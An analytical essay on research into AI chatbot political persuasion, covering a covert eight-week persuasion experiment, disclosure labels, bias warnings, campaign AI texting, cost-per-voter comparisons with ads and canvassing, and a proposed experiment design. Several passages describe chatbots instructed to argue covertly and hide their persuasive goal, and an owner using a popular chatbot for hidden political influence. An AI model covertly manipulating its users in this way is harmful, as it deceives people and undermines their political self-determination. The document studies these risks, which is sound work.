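In Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a chatbot quietly argued against its users' views on an economic policy for eight weeks and moved them by about 1 percentage point. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason not to apply the 21-point effect to a whole population, but the experiment tested only one, rather cautious, way of influencing a chatbot's users.

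### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- people who used a custom-built chatbot, which argued against their existing view whenever the policy came up naturally, without telling them so
- people who used an unmodified chatbot
- people who used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation

The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers, while the open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Since the groups differed only by chance, this comparison doesn't need a baseline from another study. The 21-point shift also shows that people were willing to change their minds about this policy, so stubbornness can't explain the covert chatbot's small effect.

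Its true effect may be zero. If each group had about 1,050 people and their initial answers predicted half the variation in their later ones, the margin of error would be about 0.06 standard deviations either way. The range would then run from slightly below zero to about 0.09, and even the top of that range is only a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

### Weak arguments or too few occasions?

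The covert chatbot could affect only people who brought up the policy, so its average effect is a product of two quantities:

**average effect = share of users who discussed the policy × effect on those users**

The reported averages don't show whether the covert effect was smaller because few users discussed the policy or because the covert arguments were less effective. If a covert conversation was as persuasive as an open one, about 9% of users (0.034 / 0.36) would have needed to have one to produce the average effect in standard deviations, or about 5% (1 / 21) using the percentage-point figures. If the share was in that range, the small number of conversations explains the whole gap. But if half the users discussed the policy, the average effect on them was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, and the covert arguments must have been much less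 effective.

The effects of covert conversations could also have faded. A user who changed their mind in the second week had time to change it back, while the open conversation came after the period of ordinary use. In the earlier British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If half the effect of a typical covert conversation had disappeared by the final survey, the share of users needed to explain the result would double, to between 10% and 19%.

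Research on conspiracy beliefs suggests that an AI can persuade people without being instructed to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot with no instruction to persuade, but which could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale. This was not detectably worse than the standard persuasive version. Another version kept its replies short, using 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and reduced belief by 13.8 points. Only a version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did much worse.

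Those conversations were at least about the conspiracy theory, whereas a covert chatbot may get only a sentence or two on trade policy in an answer about something else. It also can't argue too hard without revealing its purpose. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when researchers instructed the models to argue for a side, but had no meaningful effect when they simply gave information. An AI that hides its purpose well may also have little effect.

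Few people are likely to discuss a particular economic policy with a chatbot often, which is probably a large part of why the effect is small. A better model could make stronger arguments, but it couldn't make users more interested in the policy.

However, whoever controls a chatbot could have it raise the subject itself, which would create more chances to persuade, although users might notice and switch to a competitor. A presidential election would also come up more often in October than an economic policy would. So the experiment is good evidence about a chatbot that waits for an opening on one issue, but weaker evidence about a more aggressive chatbot or one that users ask how to vote.

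Survey experiments still give a useful estimate of what happens once a conversation starts, but readers overstate the risk when they apply that estimate to everyone who owns a phone.

### What would 1 percentage point mean across a whole service?

Multiplying a chatbot's number of users by the share whose minds it changes exaggerates its political effect. For example, if a chatbot had 300 million users and changed the minds of 1% of them, the calculation would give 3 million people persuaded.

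The chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person already believed. Doing this to everyone would push supporters and opponents of a policy in opposite directions, so total support might not change. An owner who wanted the policy to pass would have the chatbot argue only for it, and could gain little from people who already agreed. The users would also live in many countries, and some wouldn't vote.

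Suppose 60 million of the users vote in the same country and half of them oppose the owner's position. Changing the minds of 1% of those opponents would add 300,000 supporters, or 0.5% of the 60 million. If those 300,000 also switched candidates in a two-candidate race, the margin among the 60 million would change by one percentage point. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the 2024 and 2025 election experiments, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 point.

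A popular chatbot could therefore be worth about as much to its owner as an advertising campaign, but only if votes for candidates change as easily as opinions on policy. The evidence on ads and canvassing suggests they don't. The margin of error calculated above also means that the number of new supporters could be anywhere from zero to more than 800,000.

Whoever controls the service would hold this power. Campaigns can't normally buy covert arguments inside someone else's chatbot, so the 1-point gain isn't available to them. Opponents couldn't match this additional influence by buying more ads, and might not know about it.

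### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers pay too much attention to how persuasive a message is and too little to how many people see it. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. An average message that spreads widely therefore usually has more influence than a highly persuasive one that few people see.

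Tests of campaign ads support the second half of this argument. Given the spread in persuasiveness that Hewitt and colleagues found, even the best of 20 ads would typically be only about twice as persuasive as the average one.

The argument is limited because it compares messages as they circulate now, rather than what a campaign could change. A campaign that has already spent its budget on a million viewers can't multiply its audience by a hundred, but it might double its effect by choosing a better ad. More exposure also doesn't help if a message has no effect on the people who see it. The Facebook users in the 2020 study saw dozens of ads for their own party's candidate and hardly changed their votes, partly because most had already decided.

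Differences between formats can also be much larger than differences between ads. The open conversation in Kalla's experiment had ten times the effect of the covert chatbot, measured in standard deviations. If campaigns could hold such conversations with everyone, persuasiveness would matter nearly as much as reach. But the stronger format works only if people engage with it. David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that getting people to engage is hard.

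### Why an "AI-generated" label changes little

People can resist a chatbot even after they start talking to it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. This rule seems to do little to protect people from persuasion, because they usually know already.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, about one of 60 policies. They told participants that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. Every participant talked to the same chatbot, but the survey page showed them different information:

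- One group saw no disclosure, and its support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100.
- Another group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and its support rose by 13.1 points.
- The remaining group saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points.

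The experiment was precise enough to rule out the label changing the effect by more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants noticed the label, since 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But 98% to 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, which found that conversations were about as persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

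Revealing the instructions halved the effect, but this was an unusually damaging disclosure. Participants learned that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and that someone had told it to conceal this. A campaign that simply announced "this assistant supports the proposal" might lose less of the effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they disclosed both facts together and can't separate their effects. They also chose policies on which AI had been especially persuasive before.

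This result affects comparisons between chatbots and ads. Viewers can usually tell that a campaign ad is trying to persuade them, so the ad's measured effect already includes any resistance this causes. When a chatbot's purpose is hidden, it avoids some of that resistance. If the law required campaigns to reveal their chatbots' instructions, AI's advantage over ads in laboratory studies could shrink considerably.

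### Warnings of political bias

Opponents of a chatbot could make it less persuasive by attacking its neutrality. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the other party. The strongest version of this message included a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

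Without a warning, participants moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, which included a picture, they moved 0.86 points, a reduction of 28% (interval 16% to 40%). The share who completely reversed their position fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. A lighter warning without the picture reduced persuasion by 23%. Telling people that AI models can be biased, without saying in which direction, had less effect than either warning.

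People who got the warning wrote and argued more instead of giving up on the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also reported more counterarguing after learning the chatbot's purpose, which suggests that arguing back is part of how people resist. But they answered that question after giving their final opinion, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain.

By default, people seem to argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. All of them talked to an AI, but some believed their partner was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI could not really hold an opinion, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Similarly, Stanford Graduate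 School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument if they thought an AI had produced it.

An AI label might help the persuader when people would otherwise assume they were talking to a human, although Boissin and colleagues found no such advantage. The label only identifies the speaker, whereas a warning about partisan bias gives people a reason to distrust the argument, whether or not the accusation is fair. Politicians in both American parties already question the neutrality of chatbots, so future voters may be more suspicious than participants in the early experiments were. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief education can also provide some protection.

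### Dislike of AI outreach

Using AI may also hurt a campaign among people who never talk to it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact would come from a person or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or persuade.

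People rated AI outreach 0.58 points less acceptable than human outreach on a seven-point scale in the United States, and 0.55 points less acceptable in Britain. They also thought less of the organisation behind it, by about half a point in each country, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. Openly trying to persuade people had similar negative effects, and it did much more than the use of AI to make them feel that the campaign threatened their freedom to make up their own minds.

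Participants were no less willing to take part when an AI would be contacting them. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations reacted relatively well to the chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with software is less awkward than disagreeing with a stranger. AI could therefore reach some voters that canvassers can't.

What people say about an imagined conversation is a poor guide to what they do when a text arrives. Average stated willingness was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, close to the middle of the scale. When real campaigns sent the texts, about one person in a hundred replied.

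### How campaigns used AI in 2026

During the 2026 midterms, many American campaigns used AI behind the scenes. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican strategists were simulating voters' reactions to events and scanning social media for trends. One operative said persuasive phone calls by AI agents were still to come.

Text conversations arrived sooner. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that had a language model text voters using approved material. Such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that his campaign was listening. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that the bots also record what each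 voter wants, which campaigns use to shape later messages. A chatbot could therefore help a campaign even if the conversation itself changes no one's mind.

The best public figures on persuasive texting come from Wisconsin, where two organisations created a virtual assistant to support the judicial candidate Chris Taylor. It texted more than 1.1 million voters the organisers had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. That is a response rate of about 0.9%. Tadepalli cites another campaign with a response rate of 1.7%, where 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Texting is slow, so an hour may include only a few minutes of attention. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, reports that 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, a similarly low rate.

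At these rates, the conversations could have gained few votes. Even if all 10,000 replies in Wisconsin had led to real conversations, an effect of about 9 points, like that of the North Carolina canvass in a nonpartisan court race, would have gained about 900 votes. That is less than 0.1% of the number of people the chatbot texted. The real number of conversations was probably lower, because some people reply to a campaign text only to stop the messages.

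The opening text may have influenced some of the 99% who read it and didn't answer. But campaigns could send such texts long before language models existed, so the chatbot didn't add that influence.

Campaigns can also try to influence the chatbots that voters already use. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research on how chatbots answered questions about 2026 candidates. In the Georgia Senate race, chatbots repeatedly cited the website of Democrat Jon Ossoff because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. This approach avoids low response rates because the voter starts the conversation. But the chatbots aren't campaigning for Ossoff, and being cited more often is not evidence of winning more votes.

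### Influence operations

Foreign governments have had similar trouble finding an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on the covert influence operations it detected on its models. None of the five scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was responding.

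Those five cases are weak evidence about AI influence operations in general. OpenAI can catch only operations that use its own models, and the more careful ones are less likely to appear in its reports. And if nobody reads an operation's posts, we learn little about how persuasive they would be to someone who did.

More recent reports describe groups using AI to produce content quickly and in many languages. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) points out that these examples illustrate the risks but don't show how effective the influence is.

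### No effect, or one too small to detect?

Tadepalli concludes from the midterms and the failed influence operations that laboratory persuasion does not carry over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost heavily. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

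The polls are much weaker evidence than the response rates. An ad that changed minds in September would already have affected the October polls, so only persuasion in the last days of the campaign would appear as a polling error. Polls can also miss by several points for other reasons. Most of the money bought ads made with AI's help rather than conversations with AI. In the experiments on written messages, AI performed about as well as human writers, so replacing ordinary ads with AI-generated ones shouldn't have produced a large swing, even if AI conversations are very persuasive.

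AI may also have changed some votes without anyone being able to notice. Suppose 2% of voters talked with a campaign's chatbot and each conversation moved them by 3 points. The average effect across all voters would be 0.06 points, far below the margin of error of about 3 points in an ordinary poll of 1,000 people.

Even a very large field experiment would miss an effect of 0.06 points. In the canvassing example by Broockman and colleagues, detecting a 1-point effect across a whole list took about 80,000 surveys. The number of surveys needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting 0.06 points would take 80,000 / 0.06², or more than 20 million. Official turnout records are cheaper to collect on that scale, but they don't show whom people voted for.

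The same calculation limits how much hidden influence AI conversations could have had. An effect of 0.06 points could decide only an extremely close race. For these conversations to have moved a national electorate by several points, a large share of voters would have needed to take part, and the response rates don't suggest that they did. A larger effect is more plausible in a small local race, where voters know little about the candidates and a campaign can contact nearly all of them.

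The midterms therefore provide fairly good evidence that campaign chatbots did not shift opinion on a mass scale in 2026, mainly because so few people answered them. They provide almost no evidence about how persuasive the chatbots were with the voters who answered.

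## What does it cost to persuade one voter by each method?

Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter costs a campaign $48 to $74 through AI conversations and $100 through ads. AI is cheaper in their estimate because they assumed that an ad keeps only 1% of its laboratory effect in ordinary life, while a conversation keeps all of it. If both kept the same share, AI would cost roughly 50 to 75 times as much as ads.

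### How an ad comes to cost $100

The estimates for both methods follow one formula:

**cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / (effect in the survey × lab-to-field ratio)**

Political practitioners told Chen and colleagues that 1,000 views of a non-skippable YouTube ad cost about $50 during the 2024 election, or $0.05 per view. In the researchers' survey experiment, a video about college fees for undocumented immigrants still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks. If an ad had 1% of that effect, it would persuade 0.05% of viewers, or one in 2,000. Persuading one voter would then take 2,000 views and cost 2,000 × $0.05 = $100.

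A price of $50 per 1,000 views is on the high side. According to Google's own data, such ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. Ads get more expensive as an election approaches, so $50 may be realistic for October. But at Google's prices, an ad that kept just 1% of its effect would still cost only $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, less than any of the AI estimates.

The price is also for an ordinary short ad, while the 5 points come from a three-minute video. This may not matter much, since a 43-second ad on the same policy had a similar immediate effect in later experiments. However, nobody measured how much of the short ad's effect remained weeks later.

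The 5-point figure also differs from the result for college fees, which was 7 points after five weeks. It is close to the average for the survey's three policy questions. Using 7 points instead would cut the cost per persuaded voter by about 29% for both methods, so the ranking would stay the same.

### How a conversation comes to cost $74

Chen and colleagues recruited people in three ways to find out what it costs to get someone to talk to a chatbot. They added about $0.05 per conversation for running the model, then divided the total by the same 5-point effect.

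| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta ad with no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The unpaid ad ran for five days in February 2025 and cost $199.74. It reached 14,523 accounts and attracted 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. With so few conversations, the true cost of each could be anywhere from about $2.80 to $4.90, accounting for chance alone.

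Offering $1 brought in many people who only wanted the dollar. The researchers spent $96.35 on ads and $168 on gift cards, but in 59% of the conversations the user typed nothing. Only 102 people typed a message, so at least 66 of the 168 gift cards went to people who typed nothing.

The 5-point effect comes from the survey experiment, where the typical participant wrote four messages and about 100 words, which is much more of a conversation than a single message. Only 73 of the people who came for the dollar wrote two or more messages. Counting only those people raises the cost to $3.67 per conversation and $73 per persuaded voter, which removes the apparent saving from paying people.

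### Where the 1% came from

Chen and colleagues invited 17 academics and campaign practitioners to predict the lab-to-field ratio, and 12 replied. The experts read that a video had raised support for an immigration policy by 16 points immediately after viewing. They then estimated what percentage of that effect would remain one day after someone saw the video as a non-skippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

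The researchers used the lowest answer because real-world persuasion often has minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident when they estimate how persuasive something is. They called this choice conservative, and it does guard against exaggerating what ads can do, but it also favours AI in the comparison. That is defensible in a study of AI's risks, because a finding that AI poses little extra danger is more convincing if the assumptions were generous to AI. Chen and colleagues did reach that conclusion, but the price comparison alone suggests the opposite.

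Neither reason supports the 1% estimate in particular. The evidence of minimal effects is mostly about votes for candidates in general elections, but the experts were predicting opinions on an immigration policy. Overconfidence is a reason to distrust all 12 answers, including the lowest. The instructions also gave 1% as the smallest of four worked examples, which may have led someone who expected almost no effect to choose it.

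The ad-removal experiment on Facebook provides a rough check. Its estimated effect was about 3% of the effect predicted from forced viewings under a broad definition of a presidential ad, and about 7% under a narrow one. The margin of error includes the researchers' 1% and, under the narrow definition, the experts' 14%.

The ratio for a YouTube ad is probably higher than these Facebook estimates. People can scroll past a Facebook ad but have to sit through a non-skippable YouTube ad. The Facebook estimates also average over dozens of views per person, and the later views probably added little.

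### Discounting both methods

The table shows the cost per persuaded voter at different lab-to-field ratios, with the same price and survey effect as before.

| Lab-to-field ratio | Ad | AI, unpaid Meta ad | AI, Prolific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (lowest expert) | $100 | $7,360 | $4,780 |
| 14% (median expert) | $7 | $526 | $341 |
| 60% (highest expert) | $1.67 | $123 | $80 |
| 100% (no discount) | $1 | $74 | $48 |

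The published comparison uses the ad cost from the top row and the conversation cost from the bottom row. When both costs come from the same row, ads are far cheaper.

A single row isn't quite fair to AI, though, because a chatbot conversation should keep a larger share of its effect outside a survey than an ad does. Nobody asked the experts about chatbots, but ads lose much of their effect outside a survey because people aren't paying attention. Someone who types a reply to a chatbot is paying attention, and the $3.68 already includes the cost of reaching everyone who ignored the invitation.

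A chatbot conversation is unlikely to keep its full effect outside a study. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that Prolific participants were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came through Meta. Hedrih (2026) adds in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that a chatbot may seem more neutral when people meet it in a scientific study. If a conversation kept half its effect, the unpaid Meta route would cost $147 per persuaded voter.

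The two methods cost the same when:

**r(AI) / r(ad) = [c(AI) / c(ad)] × [E(ad) / E(AI)]**

Here *r* is the lab-to-field ratio, *c* is the cost of one conversation or one view, and *E* is the effect in the survey. AI is cheaper if the left side is larger than the right.

If a conversation and an ad have equal effects in surveys, the right side is 3.68 / 0.05 = 73.6, so for AI to be cheaper, a conversation must keep almost 74 times as large a share of its effect outside the survey as an ad does. A conversation probably keeps at most 100%. In that case, AI conversations with people recruited through the unpaid Meta ad can be cheaper only if ads keep less than 1.4% of their effect (100 / 73.6). For people recruited through Prolific, the limit is 2.1%.

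Which method is cheaper therefore depends mostly on how much of their effect ads keep outside the laboratory. If the median expert is right, ads are cheaper however much of its effect AI keeps. If ads keep only 1% of their effect, AI is cheaper as long as its conversations keep at least 74% of theirs on the unpaid Meta route, or 48% on Prolific.

### How many people can each method reach?

Chen and colleagues also projected how many voters each method could persuade if a campaign used it as widely as possible. The table adds the cost, calculated from their prices.

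| Method | Audience | Voters persuaded | Implied cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A month of YouTube ads | 42 million viewers | 21,000 | $2.1 million |
| AI, Meta ad offering $1 | 130 million adults | 57,000 | $4.2 million |
| AI, Prolific | 110,000 users | 5,500 | $0.3 million |

Prolific has too few users to reach many voters in a single state. A state with 3% of the country's population would have about 3,300 of its users, and talking to all of them would persuade 165.

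The Meta projection starts from the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, of whom 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The same rate among 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations, and a 5-point effect would then persuade about 57,000 people.

On these figures, AI persuades more people than ads do, mainly because the AI projection covers an audience three times as large. This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that ads are much easier to scale. The YouTube and Meta campaigns persuade similar numbers of people, 500 and about 440 for every million who see an ad.

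The conclusion is still probably right. Chen and colleagues regard 57,000 as a likely upper limit, because a university ran the ads and people respond to universities more than to other sponsors. The response rate would probably also fall as the campaign grew, since Meta's algorithm first shows ads to the people predicted to engage. If ads keep 14% of their effect instead of 1%, the same $2.1 million of YouTube ads would persuade 294,000 people.

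### The price of a vote

Chen and colleagues call their results costs per vote, but their experiments measured opinions on policies. A person can come to support lower college fees for undocumented immigrants and still vote for a candidate who opposes that policy.

The field evidence rules out a cost of $7 per persuaded voter in a presidential race. At that cost, $1,000 would persuade about 140 people, for a gain of about 280 net votes if each switched candidates. The ad-removal experiment put the upper limit on the gain from $1,000 of Facebook ads at 30 net votes, or 77 if fewer ads are counted as presidential, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. The central estimate was 14, and the result was compatible with no gain.

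The same summary gives about 6 votes per $1,000 for television ads. That figure comes from the 2008 presidential race, when the two candidates spent about $366 million on television ads and changed an estimated 2.2 million voting decisions, or roughly $170 per decision. Many of those changes cancelled out because both candidates were advertising.

Ads can also bring in donations. The ad-removal experiment could not rule out that $1,000 of Facebook ads raised $2,208 in donations, in which case the votes would have had no net cost to the campaign. The AI estimates leave out donations.

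In the 2024 election experiment, a conversation with an AI chatbot changed the margin between Harris and Trump by about 2.6 votes per 100 people, roughly estimated by halving the gap between the two chatbots. At $3.68 per conversation, $1,000 buys 272 conversations, which would gain about 7 net votes. The larger effects in Canada would gain about 25, if recruitment there cost the same. Both figures are closer to upper limits than forecasts because they don't account for fading or any other loss of effect outside the survey.

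### What canvassing costs now

The best-known cost estimate for canvassing dates from 2004, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cost of door-to-door canvassing is $19 per vote, research finds* reported that canvassers gained one extra vote for every 14 people they contacted. If they spoke to 12 people an hour and earned $16 an hour, each extra vote cost (14 / 12) × $16 ≈ $19. That is the cost of getting one more person to vote, whichever side they choose.

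That figure is too low for a major election today. Mann and Haenschen point out that researchers often run turnout experiments in local elections and primaries, where effects are easier to detect. In presidential and midterm elections, canvassers need about 33 conversations to gain one extra voter. If a canvasser now costs $30 an hour and still manages 12 conversations an hour, each extra voter costs about $82. If 80% of these extra voters back the campaign's candidate, each net vote costs about $137.

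Kalla and Broockman estimated that personal contact near a general election persuades 0.58 people per 100 conversations. At $2.50 per conversation, that is about $430 for each person who switches sides, or $215 per net vote, since each switch changes the margin by two votes. The estimate is also compatible with zero effect, so it doesn't set an upper limit on the cost.

A campaign can even pay for a canvass that loses it support. In a field experiment on campaign finance reform, *Pounding the Pavement* (Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues, 2026) found that canvassing against reform may have strengthened voters' support for it.

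| Method | Net votes per $1,000 (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Facebook ads, 2020 presidential race | 14 (−1 to 30) |
| Television ads, 2008 presidential race | 6 |
| Canvassing to get supporters to vote | 7 (3 to 12) |
| Canvassing to persuade | 5 (−4 to 13) |
| AI conversations, 2024 presidential race, with no lab-to-field discount | 7 |

The intervals for canvassing reflect uncertainty about its effect but not about the hourly cost. The intervals overlap too much to tell from the table which method is cheapest. The AI figure is also the only one from a survey experiment. If the effect were half as large outside the survey, AI would gain between 3 and 4 net votes per $1,000.

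AI looks better against canvassing when the goal is to change opinions on a policy. In the deep-canvassing experiment on immigration, support for the policies rose by 2.2 points among people who came to the door. If a canvasser costs $30 an hour and completes four of these long conversations in that time, each persuaded person costs about $340. AI would cost $147 per persuaded person even if its conversations kept only half their effect. But the canvassing result comes from real visits and lasted at least four and a half months, while the AI figure relies on a survey effect measured after five weeks.

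### What has changed since 2025?

The published version of the cost study, in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, gives a range of $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by AI, according to Hedrih. That is practically the same as in the 2025 draft, though some inputs have changed.

The models have become more persuasive. On college fees, the newer chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested had an effect of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the ad. If the same share of each effect lasts, a conversation needs to keep 49 times as large a share as an ad (73.6 × 13.5 / 20.3), down from 74. At the experts' median ratio, AI would still cost far more.

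Cheaper models would barely reduce the cost, because running the model accounts for only $0.05 of the $3.68. If the model were free to run, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to $73. The newer chatbots write more, with a median of 757 words per conversation in November 2025, compared with 258 in the original experiment. Even if the extra text tripled the running cost, the total would rise by $0.10.

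Recruitment makes up nearly all the rest of the cost, and there is little sign that it has become much cheaper. If a campaign text costs 3 cents and 0.9% of recipients reply, as in Wisconsin in 2026, each reply costs $3.33, close to what the Meta ads cost in 2025.

With the newer models' advantage, and assuming that conversations keep their whole effect, AI would match ads at these prices:

- If ads keep 14% of their effect, a conversation must cost no more than $0.54.
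- If ads keep 3%, as the Facebook experiment roughly implies, it must cost no more than $2.50. Prolific is already slightly below that price, but the Meta ads are not.

The price of ads can change too. In 2012, researchers tested Facebook ads for a state legislative candidate when 1,000 views cost about $0.23. Their central estimate works out at nearly 3,900 net votes per $1,000. At the 2020 price of $25.10 per 1,000 views, the same effect would have gained 35 net votes for the same money. Both figures have a standard error almost as large as the estimate. If competition between campaigns pushes ad prices up again, AI could become the cheaper method without becoming more persuasive, unless the price of recruiting people through ads also rises.

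A company that already has users doesn't have to recruit anyone, so a conversation costs it about $0.05, the same as a campaign pays for one view of an ad. If the ratio of lab to field effects is the same for conversations and ads, the newer models would cost about a third less than ads per person persuaded. This low cost applies only to conversations in which the subject comes up. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who gained control of a widely used AI system could exploit people's reliance on it for political information.

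## What experiment would show that AI adds something?

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues compared AI conversations with a real campaign ad, but they left out two stronger alternatives that a campaign may have: an ad that has beaten many others in testing, and a set of ads matched to different voters. A study that included both could directly measure how much AI adds beyond them. It would need many participants, because AI's lead over a good ad is smaller than its lead over no persuasive message.

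### Five groups

The study would begin with a test like the one Tappin and colleagues ran. Researchers would test perhaps 20 human-made ads for the same position on a separate sample, then use the results to pick the single ad that works best overall and to train a targeting model. They would test 20 messages written by a language model in the same way, so that both the human and AI messages benefit from selection. If the human ads are videos, researchers should turn the AI's scripts into videos on the same production budget. Otherwise the comparison would mix the quality of the writing with the effect of the format.

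New participants then go at random into one of five groups, which researchers call arms:

- a placebo, such as an unrelated video or chat
- the best tested ad, shown to everyone
- ads from the same pool, with the targeting model choosing one for each person
- the AI-written message that did best in testing
- an AI conversation

Each comparison between arms measures a different effect. The table gives invented results in percentage points. It assumes that, relative to the placebo, the best ad moves people by 4 points, targeted ads by 5, the AI-written message by 4.5 and the conversation by 7.

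| Comparison | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation minus placebo | Can AI change minds at all? | 7 |
| Best ad minus placebo | Do existing ads work on these people? | 4 |
| Targeted ads minus best ad | What does targeting add without AI? | 1 |
| AI-written message minus best ad | Does AI write better ads than people do? | 0.5 |
| Conversation minus AI-written message | Does a conversation do more than a single message? | 2.5 |
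| Conversation minus targeted ads | What does AI add to the best existing method? | 2 |

A journalist could accurately write that AI moved opinion by 7 points, but a campaign that already targets its ads would gain only 2.

Researchers should either choose which ad arm is the baseline before they see the results or report both comparisons. If they wait and use whichever arm did better, chance will tend to make the baseline look more effective than it is. With about 39,000 people per arm and two equally effective kinds of advertising, this would understate AI's lead by an average of 0.14 points.

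If a campaign could send canvassers instead of using AI, its experiment needs a sixth arm with human persuaders. That arm is awkward to run because a persuader has to be free when a participant arrives. In the British contest between AI and expert persuaders, participants assigned to a human were matched with a partner less often, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that this did not change the AI's advantage.

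### Equal time and equal money

A conversation takes longer than an ad, so people in the ad arms should spend as long on the subject as people who talk to the AI, either by watching several ads or by reading a longer text that makes the same claims as the chatbot. This version of the study would show whether talking to an AI is more persuasive once someone is paying attention.

A campaign also needs to know what the attention costs. At the prices Chen and colleagues used in their cost estimates, $10,000 buys 200,000 views of a YouTube ad or about 2,700 conversations. A study with the same number of people in each arm doesn't account for this difference. To include it, researchers would randomly divide a list of voters into five groups, spend the same sum on each and compare the groups, counting even people who ignored the campaign. The sum has to cover everything a method requires, such as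 test participants, personal data for the targeting model and staff to check the chatbot's claims.

AI could easily win a comparison with equal time and lose one with equal money. The equal-time result is more relevant to a company whose chatbot already has millions of users, while the equal-money result is more relevant to a campaign manager who has to pay for every conversation. A real campaign would probably combine methods, so another arm could get the ads plus an invitation to chat.

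### How many people would it take?

The number of participants depends mainly on the smallest difference that the study has to detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if a difference of that size exists, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result. For a yes-or-no question on which people split about evenly, the number needed in each arm is:

**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² ≈ 3.92 / d²**

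Here *d* is the difference written as a proportion, so 1 percentage point is 0.01. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half of people say yes (0.5 × 0.5), and the 2 accounts for random error in both arms.

| Difference to detect | People per arm | People in five arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 7,840 |
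| 2 points | 9,800 | 49,000 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 196,000 |
| 0.5 points | 156,800 | 784,000 |
| 0.044 points | 20 million | 101 million |

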